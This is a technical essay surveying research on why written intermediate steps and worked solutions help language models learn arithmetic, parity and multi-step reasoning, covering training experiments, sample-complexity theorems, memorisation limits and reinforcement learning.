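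These results make sense if examples mainly served to get the model to write out its reasoning. A model trained to reason already writes long solutions with checks and corrections, so an example can't help with that and may replace a good approach with a worse one. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, examples led one eight-billion-parameter model to oversimplify its reasoning. Examples also add thousands of tokens for the model to search whenever it looks something up, and some resemble the question closely enough to be mistaken for it. However, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) concludes that examples do improve reasoning models and reduce overthinking.

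Examples can still help these models. Wang and colleagues had a model compare the example with the new problem, write down which techniques should carry over, and then solve the problem with the notes but not the example in view. GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 34% without examples to 48% with this method. Writing the notes takes extra computation, but the method also did better than other ways of using extra computation on a problem. The models could evidently use a technique from a worked solution if they first wrote it down briefly and then worked without the solution in view.

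## Worked solutions in training

Some models write out steps without examples in the prompt because they learned to do so in training, where many problems come with worked solutions. Training on these solutions usually works better than training on answers alone. Limited storage explains only part of this advantage, because a model can fail to learn a direct way of answering even when its vectors have plenty of room for it.

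### Early experiments

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of math word problems, and trained GPT-3 models on its 7,500 training problems. A six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on full solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer immediately.

Besides writing steps, the model trained on solutions had far more tokens to learn from, as in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. It also didn't have to do the arithmetic itself, because the solutions contained annotations that passed each calculation to a calculator. A model that answered immediately presumably had no calculation to pass on.

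Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled experiment in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. They trained transformers with 10.6 million parameters from random weights to add numbers of up to three digits, and varied only how the training examples presented the result.

| Format | What the model writes for 128 + 367 | Examples needed to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | not reached, just over 85% with 10,000 |
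| Reversed | 594 | about 2,500 in one experiment, over 4,000 in another |
| Short steps | the digit and carry for each column, then 495 | 2,000 |
| Detailed steps | the full calculation for each column, then 495 | 1,000 |

The reversed format is the most informative because it adds no working before the answer. In the plain format, the model must write the 4 first, which can depend on every column, as with 29 + 57. In the reversed format, the first digit depends only on the 8 and the 7, and each later digit depends on two input digits and a carry. The short steps also put the carry in the text.

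The plain format seems to be harder because the model has to learn a more complicated function for its first token. Limited storage can't explain these differences, because six digits take only about 20 bits.

Steps help less when one of them is hard to learn. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of writing out the steps of a subtraction. One subtracted column by column and corrected the sign at the end. The other first compared the two numbers and swapped them if the second was larger. The models did considerably worse with the swap, mostly because they misjudged which number was larger. In *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, Yang, Li and Wipf (2025) prove a similar principle for learning from examples in the prompt, where steps make a task only as hard as its hardest step.

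The researchers also trained models on worked solutions whose steps had random digits and carries but whose final answers were correct. These models still reached full accuracy, but they needed more examples. They must have been able to compute the sum without relying on the written steps, so correct steps mainly reduced the number of examples needed. However, detailed steps also make each example much longer.

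### Finding the relevant bits

In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that intermediate steps can make a large difference to learning even when the network could represent the direct answer. Their task is a harder kind of parity in which only k of the n input bits count. The positions of those k bits stay the same throughout, and the model has to discover them from the training examples.

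Suppose the input has five bits and the answer is the parity of the bits at positions 1, 2 and 4. For the input 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, these bits are 0, 1 and 1. Their sum is even, so the answer is 0. A training example with steps gives the parity after each of these bits, which is 0, then 1, then 0.

If the examples contain only the answer, no single bit helps to predict it. Over random inputs, each of the five bits matches the answer half of the time, whether or not the answer depends on it. Knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help either. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error, but here there is almost no indication of which direction to adjust them until the model has found all three bits.

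When training examples include the intermediate steps, training can identify each relevant bit separately. The last step, for example, depends on the previous result and bit 4. When the previous result is 0, the new result always equals bit 4, and when it is 1, the new result is always the opposite of bit 4. Once the previous result is known, each of the other bits matches the new result only half of the time. Training can therefore identify bit 4 even if the model hasn't learned the earlier steps.

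The proof follows this process in a simplified transformer with one layer:

1. The feed-forward network starts to respond to the bit that matters for the current step.
2. This response makes the attention weight on that bit grow, until nearly all of the attention at that position goes to it.
3. The feed-forward network learns to combine the bit with the previous result.

Training with steps needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n, while training without them needs a number exponential in k to do any better than guessing. If 20 of 100 bits are relevant, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of relevant bits. The steps replace the single choice among these sets with 20 separate choices among 100 positions.

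The exponential bound assumes that training goes through the data only a fixed number of times and has limited memory. Answers alone contain enough information to work out the relevant set, since a program that stored all the examples and solved them as a system of equations would need only slightly more than n of them. But training a network doesn't store the examples, and the proof shows that a network with too few weights can't retain enough information about them to work out the set. This storage limit is on what the weights can hold during training, not on the hidden vector at the answer position.

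Standard transformers behaved as the theory predicts. With 100 bits, a model with one layer and one head learned the task for every k tested, from 20 to 100, when trained with intermediate steps. Without them, it failed to learn the task within the limit of ten million examples once k reached 4.

Repeating the same examples helps models learn to answer directly, as the theory allows. When the input had 20 bits and only 6 affected the answer, most models learned to do this from 10,000 examples, given up to 1,000 passes through them. A model trained on intermediate steps took 5 passes. In the direct-answer models that Wen and colleagues examined more closely, accuracy jumped only after attention had concentrated on a few positions.

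They looked for the same concentration in ordinary mathematics by running Qwen2-7B, an open model, on GSM8K problems. Its attention was more concentrated when the text included the solution steps than when it had only the question and answer. This is weak evidence, because they scored each head by its most concentrated position, and a longer text has more positions that could score highly. A version of the model trained further on mathematics also had more concentrated attention than the original when both were given the same solutions. This comparison avoids the problem because the texts are the same length, but the further training changed much more than the model's exposure to written steps.

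### What rereading contributes

In the parity task, each step depends on one input bit and one earlier result. When the researchers plotted a trained model's attention, each written token attended mainly to the next relevant bit, much like an iteration head. Rereading the input therefore keeps each step small enough to learn easily.

But easier learning doesn't always require rereading. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that intermediate steps also make parity learnable for recurrent networks. These networks can't reread their input, so they need enough memory to keep the bits they will use later. With that memory, they can still learn from the steps which bit matters at each point.

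Wen and colleagues prove that a single layer with suitable weights can answer directly, so the direct model fails on this task because training doesn't find those weights, not because it runs out of storage. A transformer carries out the easy steps by rereading, but having easy steps would help even if hidden vectors were unlimited in size.

Worked steps also provide more training signal, but in the rearrangement experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, this signal barely helped models that couldn't read back their earlier results.

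### How many examples a learner needs

Two results from 2026 concern how many training examples a learner needs when its memory and computing time are unrestricted. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) study a setting where an unknown rule produces each token from the text so far, and the token at step T is the answer. During training, the learner sees either all T tokens or only the last one. In both cases, it is tested on predicting the last token for new inputs.

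These results apply when the set of possible rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. If the learner sees all T steps, the number of examples it needs for a given accuracy doesn't depend on T. If it sees only answers, that number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the set of rules.

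For an example of the fastest growth, suppose the rule contains a long hidden list of bits and, when the prompt is the beginning of that list, outputs the bits that follow. With T = 100, an example with steps shows the next 100 bits, while an example with just the answer shows only the last of those bits.

In this theory, learning from answers alone multiplies the number of examples needed by at most a factor proportional to T. The exponential difficulty of learning parity from answers alone therefore comes from the limits of gradient training, not from a lack of information in the answers.

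Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, give a count for transformers with hard attention. For a model with L layers and W weights, a question of T tokens and a solution of T′ tokens, the number of worked solutions needed grows like

L × W × log((T + T′)W),

divided by the error rate one is willing to accept. A learner can achieve this by choosing weights that reproduce every token of every training solution. In the worst case, no other way of using the solutions needs substantially fewer examples. This supports the usual practice of training models to predict each step.

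The length of the solution matters only logarithmically, because a longer text gives attention more places to search. In the proof of the lower bound, the model writes out a large table and then looks up one entry.

| | What the result counts | With steps | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | examples for gradient training with limited memory on parity | roughly n | exponential in k |
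| Hanneke and colleagues | examples for any learner, for rules of finite VC dimension | independent of T | constant to proportional to T |
| Yang and colleagues | examples for any learner, for hard-attention transformers | about L × W × log((T + T′)W) | open question |

These worst-case counts are a poor guide to how many solutions real models need. For Llama-3-8B, L × W is about 256 billion, but models clearly learn to solve word problems from far fewer solutions. The results also leave out the computation needed to find the right weights, which is what makes the parity task hard.

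### Facts that never appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) offer another explanation, which does not depend on limited storage. In *Why think step by step?*, they argue that steps help because training texts cover related facts in small, overlapping clusters. They give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia that has to describe the climate of France's capital. The article on France names the capital, and the article on Paris describes its climate, but few articles connect France directly to the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two connections that appear often in its training data.

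The proof covers a chain of variables in which each depends on the one before, with training data that contain only neighbouring pairs. Two distant variables never appear together, so the model cannot learn directly how they are related.

Suppose three yes-or-no variables form a chain, and each has the same value as the one before it with probability 0.9. The first and third then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that has never seen the first and third together would estimate 0.5. If it reasons through the middle variable, then even if it underestimates the agreement between neighbours as 0.8, its estimate is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is much closer to the true value.

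Prystawski and colleagues used random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables and trained a small transformer on samples from each. They kept certain strongly related pairs of variables out of the training data, then asked the model to predict one variable in such a pair from the other.

| Each training sample contained | Effect of writing other variables first |
|---|---|
| variables close together in the network | much better predictions |
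| clusters that didn't match the network | predictions stayed poor |
| nearly all the variables | no substantial gain |

When the model generated its own intermediate variables, it did about as well as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from the extra positions. The model's direct predictions were almost perfect for related pairs that had appeared together in training. Training on local data with written steps was also efficient, since a model trained on all the variables, including the pairs withheld from the other models, needed over three times as much training to predict as well directly.

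The model starts from the value of a single variable, so its vectors can easily hold the question. It must read the values it has written, but it has hardly any input to reread.

This account probably applies to word problems too. A model is unlikely to have seen a problem with 14 boxes of 6 pencils, 9 broken pencils and 5 classes, but it has seen 84 − 9 many times. The account can't explain the parity results, though, because steps help enormously there even though every training example contains all the bits together with the answer. Related variables in the networks are correlated, so a model that sees them together can learn the connection directly, whereas in parity with more than one relevant bit, no single bit is correlated with the answer. Prystawski and colleagues also say their account applies less to prompts with worked examples.

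### Matching familiar steps

If a model learns each step separately, it may learn only the steps that occur in its training data. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 to add numbers from 0 to 99. They left out all sums in which both numbers were between 40 and 60, or 441 of the 10,000 possible sums. The model failed on many of these when it answered directly, especially those furthest from any training example. When the same number of sums or more were left out at random, it got everything right.

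Written steps raised the model's accuracy, but it still made errors. It could add 42 and 43, but not 47 and 48. The tens column of 47 + 48 requires 4 + 4 + 1, and the researchers had removed every sum containing this step from the training data. For 42 + 43, the model needed only 4 + 4, which it had seen in the units column of other sums. The researchers conclude that the model matched familiar cases and hadn't learned a general rule for addition. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 also failed on removed sums.

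Lee and colleagues similarly found that their models could still add in the reversed format after training on data with half of all the numbers removed. But when the training numbers never had a 5 in the units place, accuracy on sums with a 5 there was only 66%.

This is a good objection to the idea that worked solutions teach a model the procedure itself. It is compatible with the other explanations, however, because steps greatly reduce the number of cases the model has to learn. There are a million sums of two numbers below 1,000, but a single column has only 200 possible combinations of two digits and a carry (10 × 10 × 2). A model that only matches cases can therefore solve nearly every sum if it has seen these 200 steps and can fetch the right digits for each one by rereading.

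Hu and colleagues got models to generalise further by putting a short program for addition in the prompt. They trained the models to repeat the relevant line of the program and the current values at each step. After training on numbers of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% when trained on ordinary written steps. GPT-3.5 got over 95% of twelve-digit sums right after training on only 100 examples.

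This method relies heavily on restating, which the researchers suggest helps partly because the model doesn't have to refer back to distant text. The remaining errors were mostly in simple operations, such as removing two digits from the end of a list when the program called for one. These models are now old, and newer ones have seen far more arithmetic, so the same gaps may be hard to find in them.

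### What steps can't save

Steps don't help a model store more unrelated facts. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, studied how many parameters a transformer needs to memorise N questions with arbitrary one-token answers. When each parameter has a fixed number of digits, the requirement for some datasets grows in proportion to N, whether or not the model writes intermediate tokens. (This ignores smaller factors such as logarithms.)

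A counting argument makes the lower limit plausible. Once the weights are fixed, a model that always chooses the most probable token gives one answer to each question, however much it writes first. The number of different answer sets it could be trained to produce therefore can't exceed the number of possible weight settings. Suppose a million questions have random answers from 0 to 9. The answers contain about 3.3 million bits, so a model with 16 bits per weight needs at least about 208,000 weights to reproduce them all. Writing steps can't lower this number, because the model computes every step from the question and the same weights.

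Intermediate tokens therefore help a model work around the limits of its activations, but they don't let its weights store more arbitrary data. If a model has never learned when Chopin's father was born, it can't recover the date by reasoning for longer.

Yu and colleagues describe mathematical reasoning as "essentially a memorization problem" and conclude that intermediate steps don't make transformers more powerful on every reasoning task. The theorem supports this conclusion, but it has little bearing on ordinary mathematics. The answers to addition problems, unlike random answers, follow a rule, so a model can store and reuse 200 single-column steps instead of storing a separate entry for each of a million sums.

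### Learning steps without written solutions

With reinforcement learning, developers no longer need a written solution for every training problem. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. Aghajohari and colleagues trained their Delethink model this way.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used a related signal to train a separate model that judged solutions. They generated 100 attempts at each problem and labelled each one only by whether its final answer was correct. Some attempts reached the right answer through faulty reasoning and were still labelled correct. A reward based only on final answers has the same weakness.

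Reinforcement learning also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, since otherwise there are no successful attempts to reinforce. Training on human solutions first can get the model to that point. Through reinforcement learning, it can then learn steps, such as copying out parts of the question, that work better for it than the ones people write. The proofs about learning from correct steps don't cover reinforcement learning, because the model has to find the steps itself.
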